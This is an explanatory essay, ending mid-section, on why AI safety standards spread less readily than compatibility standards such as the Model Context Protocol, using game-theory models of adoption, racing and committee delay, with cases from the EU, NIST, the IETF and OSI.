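# When Technical Safety Standards Take Hold During Fast AI Progress

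## What a technical safety standard is and what taking hold means

A technical standard is a written specification meant for many parties to follow in the same way. Familiar examples specify the thread of a screw, the impact a crash helmet must absorb, or the method a laboratory uses to measure lead in drinking water. Since the late 2010s, standards bodies have also been writing standards for artificial intelligence, covering vocabulary, how companies manage AI systems, and tests of what a system can do. Some of these standards are meant to make products work together, while others are meant to prevent harm. Those meant to prevent harm are harder to get adopted, because following them can cost a firm money or slow it down while its rivals keep releasing new systems.

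Specialists use the word "standard" more narrowly. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the definition used by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which is "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", with rules or guidelines for repeated use. By that definition, neither NIST's own voluntary guidelines nor a company's safety policy is a standard. The wider sense, in which formal approval is one of several ways to become a standard, is more useful for AI because guidelines and company policies contain a good deal of the testing practice that developers follow.

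### Compatibility, safety and evaluation

A compatibility standard lets products from different makers work together. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives as examples the thread size of nuts and bolts and the communication protocols that all internet devices share. An AI example is the Model Context Protocol, which the developer Anthropic published in 2024 to give models a common way to connect to outside tools and data. NIST notes that protocols for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software) sometimes arise outside formal standards bodies.

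Compatibility standards benefit from network effects, which are the gains each user of a product gets when more people use compatible products. These gains can be direct, as when each new telephone subscriber is one more person to call. They can also come through other goods, as when more owners of a games console attract more games, which in turn attract more owners. A firm that adopts a popular compatibility standard therefore benefits immediately. This helps explain why a typical laptop contains so many compatibility standards, between 250 and 500 according to an estimate cited by Farrell and Simcoe.

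A safety standard sets a minimum level of protection against harm, whether or not products work together. A cyclist's helmet that meets the standard protects its wearer equally well whether or not other cyclists' helmets meet it. The newest example in AI is EN 18286, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard covers the quality management system of companies that provide "high-risk" AI, such as systems for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Unlike a helmet standard, which requires the helmet itself to absorb a blow, EN 18286 requires a company to follow procedures, on the theory that a well-run company makes safer systems.

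An evaluation standard fixes how testers measure a property of a system and which results count as a pass or as a trigger for action. In the American test for child-resistant medicine packaging, for example, testers give the package to young children for ten minutes, show them halfway through how it opens, and pass the design only if at least 80% of the children still fail to open it. AI has no standard this settled. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its announcement of a draft open for comment until March 2026, that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Another draft followed in November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the US government now uses in place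 of "artificial intelligence", according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). Both drafts deal with good testing practice. For now, the results that require someone to act are set mostly in the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

Without an evaluation standard, nobody can tell whether a product meets the minimum in a safety standard, so safety standards depend on progress in evaluation standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that standards bodies had concentrated on terminology, were beginning to turn to management processes, and had more to do on measurement and product testing. By March 2026, NIST ranked testing methods among the topics that were both urgent and ready for standardisation. But it listed test datasets and conformity assessment (in which the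 maker or an outsider checks that a product meets a standard) among the topics that still needed more scientific work. A testing method is only partly useful without agreed data to run it on and an agreed way to check the outcome.

### Three ways a standard comes about

Some standards emerge from the market, where rival designs compete for early customers and the winner becomes a de facto standard, widely used without formal approval. In the contest between the video disc formats Blu-ray and HD-DVD, Sony built a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation console to win users, and the film studios helped settle the outcome. Markets can decide quickly, but Farrell and Simcoe cite research in which the early announcement of a rival format, DIVX, temporarily slowed the uptake of DVDs because cautious buyers waited to see which format would survive.

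Others come out of negotiation in a standards body, an organisation in which interested parties agree on standards, usually by consensus, which need not be unanimous. Most accredited bodies require a supermajority vote and a formal response to every objection made in good faith. They typically have no power to enforce the result. Publication instead signals to others that the members intend to use the standard. There is some evidence that this signal works. Farrell and Simcoe describe a study in which patents that firms had disclosed to standards bodies drew more citations once the body endorsed the standard. They also explain that, in theory, a committee reaches a common standard more often than a market contest does, but takes longer.

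A government or a powerful firm can also impose a standard. AT&T long set the rules for attaching equipment to the American telephone network. Economists would call it a dominant vendor in those years, meaning a firm whose market position lets it set terms that others must follow. Wal-Mart pushed suppliers of radio tags towards one specification by committing to it, and the US communications regulator coordinated the switch from analogue to digital television. Imposing a standard avoids deadlock, but the quality of the result depends on who imposes it. Farrell and Simcoe warn that governments may lack expertise, fall under the industry's influence, or lock a market into the technology they backed.

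These routes often mix. For example, Microsoft submitted its office file formats to ISO after requests from the European Union. Farrell and Simcoe count converters as another path to compatibility, since an adapter lets several standards coexist. Safety has no real equivalent, because an adapter can join plugs of different shapes but cannot supply protection that neither product has.

Documents from standards bodies are mostly voluntary, but they become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* explains. Harmonised standards in European law fall in between. A company may ignore a harmonised standard, but if it follows one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that its product meets the matching legal requirements. The Commission describes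 this as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authority now has to disprove conformity. EN 18286 gained this status in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, though the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties it helps companies to meet.

The US government's framework for testing frontier models is at the voluntary end of the range. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether a firm follows the framework.

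### When a standard takes hold

A standard takes hold if firms adopt it, follow it in practice, and at some point make a different decision than they would have made from commercial interest alone. The last condition rarely matters for popular compatibility standards, because following them is mostly in firms' commercial interest. It matters most for safety standards, because a safety standard that only requires what every firm would have done anyway adds only paperwork, even if every firm follows it.

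Suppose a standard requires developers to give an outside laboratory four weeks with each new frontier model before release, and to hold the model back if the laboratory finds that it gives real help to a novice trying to make a pathogen. A developer adopts the standard by publicly committing to it. It follows the standard if it gives the laboratory the full four weeks every time, with the same model that customers will get. The standard changes a decision when the developer delays a launch because the laboratory found real help, or pays for safeguards it would otherwise have skipped.

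Adoption is the easiest of these to observe, but it is the weakest evidence that a standard has taken hold. Showing that the standard changed a firm's decision is much harder, because it requires some idea of what the firm would have done without it. The usual signs are delays, withdrawn features and unplanned costs. Their absence proves little, because a developer that knows the rule is coming may build in safeguards a year ahead, so the laboratory finds no problems and no launch is delayed. The same signs would be missing if the standard were too lax for any model to fail. Earlier design choices and budgets can distinguish these cases, as can a comparison with firms that never adopted the standard.

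A bad standard can also take hold. QWERTY took hold, but Farrell and Simcoe note that economists still dispute whether it left typists stuck with an inferior keyboard. A safety standard could likewise take hold and delay products without protecting anyone. Taking hold is necessary for a safety standard to be worth having, but not sufficient.

### Four forms of bypass

A standard that does not take hold is bypassed. This happens when firms ignore it, comply only on paper, or rewrite it once it starts to constrain them, or when the technology advances beyond what it covers.

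A developer can ignore the invented laboratory rule by never signing up, or by signing up and launching without calling the laboratory. Meeting the rule only on paper takes more care. The developer gives the laboratory its four weeks, but with an earlier and weaker version of the model, or after setting a launch date that nobody has the authority to move, and its records are still in order. Management standards such as EN 18286 seem particularly vulnerable to this, since auditors can examine only procedures and documents, and a company can run excellent procedures that never stop a product.

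Rewriting happens later, once the standard has become burdensome. For example, a model fails the test, and the next edition replaces "real help" with "decisive help". A standard can be outgrown, by contrast, without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, a laboratory designed its test for one model answering one person's questions, but customers now run many copies of the model together for days, with access to software tools. The laboratory still uses the old test, so a pass is no longer much evidence that the model is safe as customers use it.

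Revising a standard can bring it up to date or weaken a rule that someone finds inconvenient, and it is hard to tell from outside which has happened. The timing and direction of the change help. A revision deserves suspicion if it comes soon after the standard has blocked a product and loosens the rule that blocked it, but not if it replaces a test every model now passes with a harder one. ISO and its sister body typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, though a committee can start sooner. A slow cycle makes it difficult to weaken a standard for convenience, but it also makes the standard more likely to become outdated. A fast cycle has the opposite weakness, and there may be no speed that avoids both problems.

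### Who writes AI standards, and how fast AI moves

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42, which ISO dates from 2017. ISO counted 6 published standards from the committee in late 2020, and iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a reseller's catalogue, lists 45. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers AI management systems. CEN and CENELEC draft the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, in ten areas that the Commission chose. NIST publishes voluntary guidelines and has begun to write "zero drafts", early texts that it plans to hand to a standards body, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST's AI centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), drafts evaluation practices and tests individual models. Its independence is in some doubt because officials there had been asked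 to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). AI developers write safety frameworks and many of the protocols for agents.

NIST lists "trailing the technology" among the features that set AI standards apart from many others. The European Commission adopted its request for AI standards in May 2023, according to a Council of the EU timeline, and the first of them, EN 18286, arrived more than three years later. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was founded in July 2023, after the request went out, and in April 2026 NIST's centre was evaluating its V4 Pro model. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, at most eleven weeks later, and the centre assessed that too. The public comment period on the uplift draft alone lasts ninety days, which is longer than that gap. If a model worth a government assessment appeared only every eleven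 weeks, more than twenty would arrive within one five-year revision cycle. The actual number could be higher, because these two models come from just two of the companies at work.

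## Why compatibility standards spread unaided and safety standards often do not

Some standards spread even when AI is progressing fast. While European committees were still drafting the first standards for the AI Act, rival AI companies began connecting their products through the same protocol without any government asking them to. Standards that protect the public rarely spread so easily. Much of the difference comes from what happens to a firm that follows a standard when its rival does not.

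### Why firms stay with a shared design

Farrell and Simcoe describe the choice of a compatibility standard as a game between two firms, North and South. Each firm has its own design and can use either that design or its rival's. If both use the same design, their products work together and each firm earns C. The firm whose design they share also earns D. If each keeps to its own design, each earns B.

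Suppose C is 6, B is 2 and D is 3. If both firms use North's design, North earns 9 and South earns 6. South would prefer that both use its design, but if it goes back to that design alone, its earnings drop from 6 to 2. North has even less reason to switch. If both use South's design, the positions reverse, and again neither firm gains by switching. Game theorists call each outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Both outcomes are stable whenever C exceeds B, however large D is. Nobody needs to inspect or fine the firms, because a firm that departs from the standard immediately loses the benefits of compatibility.

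Agreeing on a design is harder than staying with one, and how hard depends on D. If D is close to zero, a meeting may be enough to settle the matter. As D grows, each firm pushes harder for its own design. D can come from patents that a firm hopes to license, a large base of existing customers whose equipment would be costly to upgrade, or a head start. Farrell and Simcoe point out that short product lives in information technology leave firms little time to profit from a new standard, so a firm that is behind may try to block or delay it, as happened with Wi-Fi. In a standards body, the same conflict slows the committee.

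These fights do not always have a single winner. The contest over 56K modems ended in a compromise protocol with elements of both designs. Two rival mobile phone technologies, CDMA and TDMA, each kept a significant share of the world market. Sometimes compatibility is worth too little for anyone to insist on it. JPEG, GIF and several other image formats coexist because they suit different uses.

### Waiting too long and moving too soon

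An industry can remain stuck on an old standard even when everyone would gain from a new one. Economists call this excess inertia. The opposite, excess momentum, occurs when an industry switches even though it would have done better to stay with the old standard.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 how excess inertia can arise. *The Economics of Networks*, an online survey of the field, explains their model. Users can switch to a new technology in either of two periods and cannot switch back. The most eager users switch at once, and the most reluctant never do. Those in between switch in the second period only if someone else switched in the first. If every user is in this middle group, nobody switches, even though all of them might prefer that everyone did.

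In an invented example, two firms, North and South, each earn 5 on the old standard and would each earn 8 if both moved to the new one. A firm that moved alone would earn 1. Each would follow if the other moved first, but neither knows this about its rival. If North thinks there is a 50% chance that South would follow, it can expect to earn 4.5 on average by moving first, which is less than the 5 it is sure to earn by waiting. South makes the same calculation, so both stay on the old standard.

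Inertia in this model depends on incomplete information. If North knew that South would follow, it would move first, because doing so would be worth 8. Remedies that reduce this doubt can therefore work, and *The Economics of Networks* lists communication, contracts and committees among them, along with low introductory prices.

A year later, Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) described a kind of inertia that can occur even when firms know each other's preferences. When an industry can switch only gradually, the earliest adopters have few compatible partners for a time. They bear most of the burden of the transition, while later adopters share the benefit, so too few may be willing to begin. Excess momentum can arise for a related reason, because new users who choose the new standard may ignore the people they leave stranded with old equipment. Farrell and Saloner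 also found that a temporary price cut could keep a new standard out permanently, and that announcing a product early could be critical to its success.

These are all coordination failures. Firms may choose a bad standard or choose too late, but each wants to use the same one as the others. Once they share a standard, a firm's promise to use it is easy to believe because breaking the promise would hurt that firm.

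### The payoffs of a safety standard

Now suppose North and South are AI developers, and a safety standard calls for each to give an outside laboratory two weeks of access to every new model before release. Five quantities determine whether a developer adopts the standard. The lower-case letters are unrelated to the capitals above.

- b is the developer's own benefit, such as fewer accidents and lawsuits.
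- c is the cost of preparing for the test and fixing what it turns up.
- d is the delay to the release, in months.
- v is the value of a month's lead over the rival.
- s is any reward for conforming, such as an order from a customer who insists on the test.

If both developers adopt, both release late and neither gains a lead, so each earns b + s − c. If neither adopts, each earns 0 extra. If only North adopts, South releases d months earlier than North and gains a lead worth d × v. North loses the same amount, which leaves it with b + s − c − d × v.

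Consider North's choice when South has adopted. North earns b + s − c by adopting and d × v by refusing. When South has refused, North earns b + s − c − d × v by adopting and 0 by refusing. In both cases adoption pays under the same condition:

**b + s − c > d × v**

Whatever its rival does, a developer adopts the safety standard only if its net gain from the standard is larger than the value of the lead it gives up. South's decision changes how much North earns but not which choice is better for North. In the compatibility game, by contrast, a rival's adoption is the main reason to adopt. A standards body's endorsement signals what others intend to do, so it can settle the choice of a compatibility standard, but with these payoffs it gives North no reason to adopt a safety standard.

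An example shows how much depends on v. Let b be 5, c be 2, d be half a month and s be 0, so that the net gain from adopting is 3. The table gives North's payoff first and South's second.

| Outcome | v = 2, s = 0 | v = 10, s = 0 | v = 10, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |
| Only North adopts | 2, 1 | −2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Only South adopts | 1, 2 | 5, −2 | 5, 2 |
| Neither adopts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

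When a month's lead is worth 2, a lone adopter loses only 1 from the two-week delay, and both developers adopt. When a month's lead is worth 10, a lone adopter loses 5. North and South each do better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and earn 0, although each would have earned 3 if both had adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Talking does not solve it, because even a developer certain that its rival will adopt earns 5 by refusing and only 3 by adopting.

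A reward of 4 for conforming raises the net gain to 7, and both developers adopt again. Any reward above 2 would have been enough, and it could come from the law or from customers, insurers and auditors. Shortening the test can also work. If the laboratory needed one week instead of two, the loss from the delay would be 2.5, which is less than the net gain of 3 without a reward, so both developers would adopt anyway.

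Rapid progress affects the standard mainly through v, the value of a month of sales. Suppose a new model can earn 30 before a better one replaces it. If that takes 15 months, each month of sales is worth 2. If it takes three months, each is worth 10. Developers who would accept a test in a slow market would therefore reject the same test, at the same cost, in a fast one. The two Chinese models that NIST's centre assessed in 2026 came out at most eleven weeks apart, so three months is not an extreme assumption. But the argument assumes that each generation of models earns about as much as the last. If earnings per model fell in proportion to its time on the market, v would not rise.

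Earlier models of AI development have similar features. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) assumed that the technical standards needed for greater safety are costly and slow a developer down. In that model, firms cut safety to improve their chance of winning a race, which encourages their competitors to cut it too. A windfall clause is a promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI, so in the terms used here it would reduce v. *Both eyes open* (2023) considered a regulator that can catch firms skipping precautions and slow their development down. Such a regulator would instead target the head start, since a developer that expects to lose it has less reason to refuse the test.

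### What the adoption rule leaves out

The game assumes that a developer that adopts the standard also follows it. Suppose instead that the reward of 4 goes to anyone with the right paperwork, and that developers can fake the paperwork without effort or penalty. With v at 10, a developer that fakes the test while its rival waits two weeks gets the reward plus a lead worth 5, for a total of 9, whereas honest adoption would have earned it 7. If both fake, each earns 4, and the prisoner's dilemma returns in a new form. A reward for conforming therefore works only if somebody can tell real compliance from fake compliance.

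The reward may also depend on how many firms conform. Customers might ignore a safety certificate that only one developer holds but expect one once it becomes normal. If s is 0 for a lone adopter and 4 when both adopt, then with v at 10 a developer does better by adopting if its rival adopts (7 against 5) and by refusing if its rival refuses (0 against −2). The safety standard then works like a compatibility standard, with two stable outcomes in which either both firms adopt or neither does. An endorsement or a public promise could move them from the second outcome to the first. This seems to me the most hopeful variant of the game, though it requires customers who care about safety.

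North and South also choose only once, whereas real developers release one model after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that continuously adjust their speed, from a complete pause to the maximum. A safety threshold rises over time, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes it. If the firms are level and only slightly above the threshold, both can pause without binding promises. But racing at full speed can also be an equilibrium, and with a linear hazard it can remain one even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms' maximum speed. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes, in discussing this work, that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities.

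The game also assumes that the developers are equal. A firm far ahead of its rivals may lose little from a two-week delay, so its payoffs can be quite different. Finally, the payoffs include only what the firms earn, so harm to the public is included only to the extent that it affects a developer through b or s. The game can therefore explain whether a standard spreads but not whether it is worth having.

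### The Model Context Protocol and testing before release

AI companies face both kinds of standard, which allows a rough check of the argument. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) links models to outside tools. According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), its designers originally had in mind a single application, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop, talking to a program on the same computer.

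Less than two years later, customers of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, were using the protocol heavily. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users more than doubled in August 2026 and reached 98 times their January level. A tool call is a model's request to an outside program, such as a request to send an email. The foundation promotes the protocol, so it has good reason to publicise growth, and the 98-fold increase could be from a small base. But it also gives one absolute figure, more than a million calls in a month at the email service Resend. Even allowing for some salesmanship, OpenAI's customers were plainly relying on a competitor's design.

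The compatibility game explains this well. A company that writes one MCP connector can offer its service to users of many different models, and a model developer that supports MCP can use existing connectors. Those gains make C large. D may be modest, because an industry foundation now hosts the protocol and rivals have less reason to fear that Anthropic will change it for its own advantage. By October, ten months after its launch, the foundation had 305 member organisations, including Ant Group and the Royal Bank of Canada (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Membership is weaker evidence of adoption than traffic, since an organisation can join without using the protocol.

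Growth on this scale also seems to have weakened inertia. Originally, an application and a server kept a connection open throughout their exchange. In July 2026 the maintainers replaced this with self-contained requests that any available server can answer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes this as a break with the earlier standard. Farrell and Saloner's early adopters have reason to fear such a break because it can leave them stranded. But if ChatGPT's traffic in August was 98 times its January level, January's traffic was only about 1% of August's. When most use is still to come, the installed base does less to keep a standard from changing. The planned changes Jaiswal lists include a policy for retiring old features, which should give early adopters some warning.

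By contrast, incentives discourage extra testing before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. That risk is d × v in the adoption rule. The report adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work over the long term is limited.

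Developers do sign up to safety commitments that do not slow them down. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord requires safety controls and audits in four layers but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Such a commitment may be costly to carry out, but if it causes little delay, the adoption rule predicts that firms will accept it more readily than a mandatory wait.

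Safety practices could be more common than they look, because a decision to hold back a model may never become public, whereas every tool call leaves a trace that someone can count. MCP is also fairly easy to adopt, and an easy safety practice might have spread well too. The contrast in adoption is what we would expect from the two games, but it cannot show that network effects alone caused it.

MCP also suggests how a safety measure could spread the way a compatibility standard does. The July 2026 changes that Jaiswal describes include stricter authorization, which governs who can access what. If servers refuse connections that do not meet the new requirements, a developer that wants the benefits of MCP has to adopt the protection too. In the adoption rule, access to the network becomes the reward s. This can work for protections applied when systems connect. It is harder to see how it would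 make a developer spend two more weeks testing a model for dangerous knowledge, because a protocol can check a credential much more easily than it can check what testing was done before release.

### Racing when the danger is shared

In the adoption game, an accident is a problem for the firm that caused it, but some of the accidents that AI researchers fear would harm careful and careless developers alike. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes this shared harm in a model of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI brings catastrophe but delays its arrival. According to the Harris School of Public Policy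 (2026), where two of the three economists work, the model rests on the beliefs that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe, however uncertain, would hurt every firm no matter which one caused it.

In the model, firms are often not careful even though they share the danger, and adding competitors makes this worse. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

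Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and a 40% chance of going well, in which case the winner gains 100. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 20. But if its rival will build AGI regardless, a firm that stays out expects to lose 60, because the catastrophe would still reach it. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning and the risk stays the same, it expects to lose only 40. Both firms would be better off if neither built AGI, but each does better by racing if the other is going to race.

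It is less clear how far to trust the result about the number of firms. Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a year before the joint paper. In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Gan's model is closer to the 2026 result, since more labs make each lab race harder if the total hazard at a given research effort does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down as others join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how a model relates speed to danger. The case for a shared rule holds either way, because risk is too high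 in all these models once two firms compete.

Extra resources also have mixed effects. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a small market it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because firms spend some of those resources on safety. Past the critical market size, the effect on risk reverses. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. A cautious public project could help in some circumstances, partly because private competitors may become more careful in response.

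The models also differ on what one firm can achieve alone. In the simple adoption game, North's restraint has no effect on South's choice. In the Harris School's account, if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, and that under some prize structures rivals need not slow down at all. Much depends on whether the commitment is convincing, because a public promise that a company can withdraw when a rival pulls ahead is unlikely to influence that rival much.

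In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they would take 69 months. The probability of catastrophe is 75% with racing and 4.1% with the common rule. Making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, but leaving its research effort free, lowers the probability only to 53.6%. If that is roughly right, a standard that demands safety work without affecting speed would miss most of the available benefit. But Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the ranking of the policies is more informative than the percentages.

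A common rule could also attract support from the firms it restrains. Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies calling for industry-wide regulation may be acting partly in their own interest, because shared limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In the worked example, when a month's lead is worth 10 and there is no reward, North will not adopt the two-week test alone, but it would welcome a rule that also binds South, since it would then earn 3 instead of 0. It would earn even more, 5, if the rule delayed only South.

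## Writing a standard by committee while the technology moves

Somebody has to write a common rule before it can bind North and South. Committees of volunteers write most technical standards, and many of the volunteers work for firms that the standard will affect. The committees seek consensus, which can take years to reach. This delay is a bigger problem in AI than in slower industries, because the models a committee had in mind at its first meeting may no longer be on sale by its last.

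### Why agreement takes time

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner compared committees with markets in 1988, using two firms with the same preferences as North and South in the compatibility game. In a committee, the firms talk until one gives in, which Simcoe (2010) describes in *Standard Setting Committees* as a war of attrition. In a market, each firm can commit to a design without talking and hope the other follows, but both may commit to different designs at the same time. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee takes longer but is more likely to reach agreement, and that this advantage outweighs the delay. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but may also go ahead alone, did better than a pure committee.

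The payoffs from the compatibility game give an idea of how long such talks last. Suppose, as before, that a shared design earns each firm 6 and its owner 3 more, and that each month without agreement costs each firm 0.3. If a firm that holds out for another month has a 10% chance of its rival giving in, it expects to gain 0.3 from the extra 3, exactly what it loses by waiting. Neither firm can then gain by behaving differently. The talks last about five months on average, and the delay costs the two firms a combined 3, the same amount as the owner's extra payoff.

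The talks last twice as long if the prize doubles to 6, and half as long if a month's delay becomes twice as expensive. Rapid progress can therefore shorten the talks by making a lost month more costly, or lengthen them by giving a firm with a product nearly ready more to lose. If delay costs the firms nothing, neither has any reason to give in.

Simcoe's own model also lets members bargain and improve their designs while they talk, as real committees do. Each member sponsors a design. In every round, taking part reduces each member's payoff, and each may come up with a better design. The member with the best design then proposes it and can offer concessions to win the others over, such as cheap patent licences or a technical compromise. The standard passes only if everyone accepts, which they do once the quality of the best design reaches a threshold, q*. This threshold depends partly on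 ω, the private gain from having one's own design chosen, and γ, the value to the recipient of a concession that reduces the giver's payoff by 1.

An invented example with two members shows how the threshold moves. Each member loses 0.8 per round, and concessions are worthless (γ = 0). The best design in any round is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 10, and equally likely to come from either member. If it becomes the standard, both members gain its quality, and its sponsor also gains ω.

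When ω is 0, the members accept any design of quality 6 or more, which takes 2.5 rounds on average. When ω is 6, they accept only designs of quality 8 or more, and the average wait doubles to five rounds. If a rival proposes a design of quality 7, a member would earn 7 by accepting it but can expect 8 by continuing, because its own design might pass next time and earn it the extra 6. The standard that passes is better by 1 on average, but each member spends 2 more to get it.

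If concessions worked perfectly (γ = 1), the sponsor could compensate its rival for accepting the design of quality 7, and the threshold would drop back to 6. Simcoe's general result is that committees take too long only when members stand to gain privately and lack an efficient way to compensate each other. Otherwise, the time goes into finding a better design and is worthwhile.

### The slowdown in internet standards

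Simcoe tested the model on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that maintains TCP/IP, the protocols that carry data across the internet. Its early members were mostly academic and government researchers. As the internet opened to business, the private sector's share of participants rose from roughly half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. To measure this change in each committee, Simcoe used the percentage of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

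Standards first submitted to the IETF in 1993 took an average of 490 days to reach their final version, while those submitted in 2001 took 1,002. Committees can slow down for reasons other than conflict, such as a busy chair or a more complicated technology, so Simcoe used as a control group the documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing them as standards, which describe experiments or give advice on implementation. They go through the same review, often in the same committees, but nobody has to comply with them and firms have little reason to fight over them. These documents slowed down too, from 221 days to 692, which suggests that a good part of the delay had nothing to do with conflict.

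Standards slowed down more than the unendorsed documents as a committee became more commercial. In the main comparison of 1,166 published documents, each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days. Participation rose by about 30 points between 1993 and 2003, so commercialisation added roughly eight months to a typical standard. The effect was larger where the technology was moving faster. Across six technical areas, it ranged from about zero to 11.7 days per point. It was strongest among protocols for applications such as instant messaging, where new standards threatened products that firms had already built. The basic protocols underneath were in place before most of the businesses arrived.

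Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer still, relative to the control group. Simcoe attributes this to such authors having little to trade. Unlike a large vendor, a professor usually cannot offer a patent licence or a favour in another committee.

The estimate of 7.8 days is open to question because drafts were not assigned to the two groups at random. Authors who meet strong opposition may settle for an unendorsed document, which would hide some of the conflict. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 12.3 days, with a wide margin of error, while comparing documents only within the same committee lowered it to 5.4. A second measure of conflict, based on patents held by authors' employers, had no clear effect in the main comparison. Simcoe also does not conclude that the delay was harmful overall. Slower standards drew more citations, which may mean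 that they were better or only that they mattered more.

The IETF probably reaches agreement more easily than a committee writing AI safety standards would. It writes compatibility standards, and Simcoe's model assumes everyone gains once the committee agrees. A committee on a safety standard may include members who would prefer no standard.

### How long a finished standard stays useful

How much damage a delay does depends on how soon the standard would have gone out of date anyway. Suppose a standard takes three years to draft. If it would be useful for five years from the day drafting starts, it has two useful years in force. If it would be useful for only two years, it is out of date before drafting ends.

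In October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to EU standard setting that would cut the average drafting time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The table includes both figures.

| Drafting time | In force if useful for 5 years | In force if useful for 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years (current EU average) | none | none |
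| 4 years (Commission's proposal) | 1 year | none |
| 3 years | 2 years | none |
| 18 months | 3.5 years | 6 months |

A draft that takes three years to write has two useful years left, and eight more months of argument, as at the IETF, would use up a third of that time. Starting a new edition every year does not help if each edition takes longer to write than it stays useful, because every edition is out of date when it comes out. A committee can keep changing its draft to follow the technology, but this reopens settled points and increases T.

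L varies widely between standards. A requirement that a company keep records of what its AI system did could stay useful for a decade. A test built around one model answering one person's questions might not last two years. Committees can therefore write some AI standards at their usual pace, but not others.

### OSI against TCP/IP

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) is the best-known standard to arrive too late, even though governments backed it. ISO set up a committee in 1977 to design OSI as a family of protocols that would let computers from any manufacturer communicate. Many networks at the time ran on a single maker's protocols, such as IBM's Systems Network Architecture. The OSI committees had to satisfy computer makers, telephone companies and governments from many countries, and several of these parties had products or networks to protect.

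The OSI committees published a reference model in 1984 that divided networking into seven layers. It was a plan for future standards, so engineers could not install it. The detailed protocols followed over several years, and the committees often included more than one option when members could not agree. The OSI transport protocol came in five classes, partly because telephone companies and computer makers disagreed about how much of the work the network itself should do. Because of these options, two products could both conform to OSI and still fail to work together.

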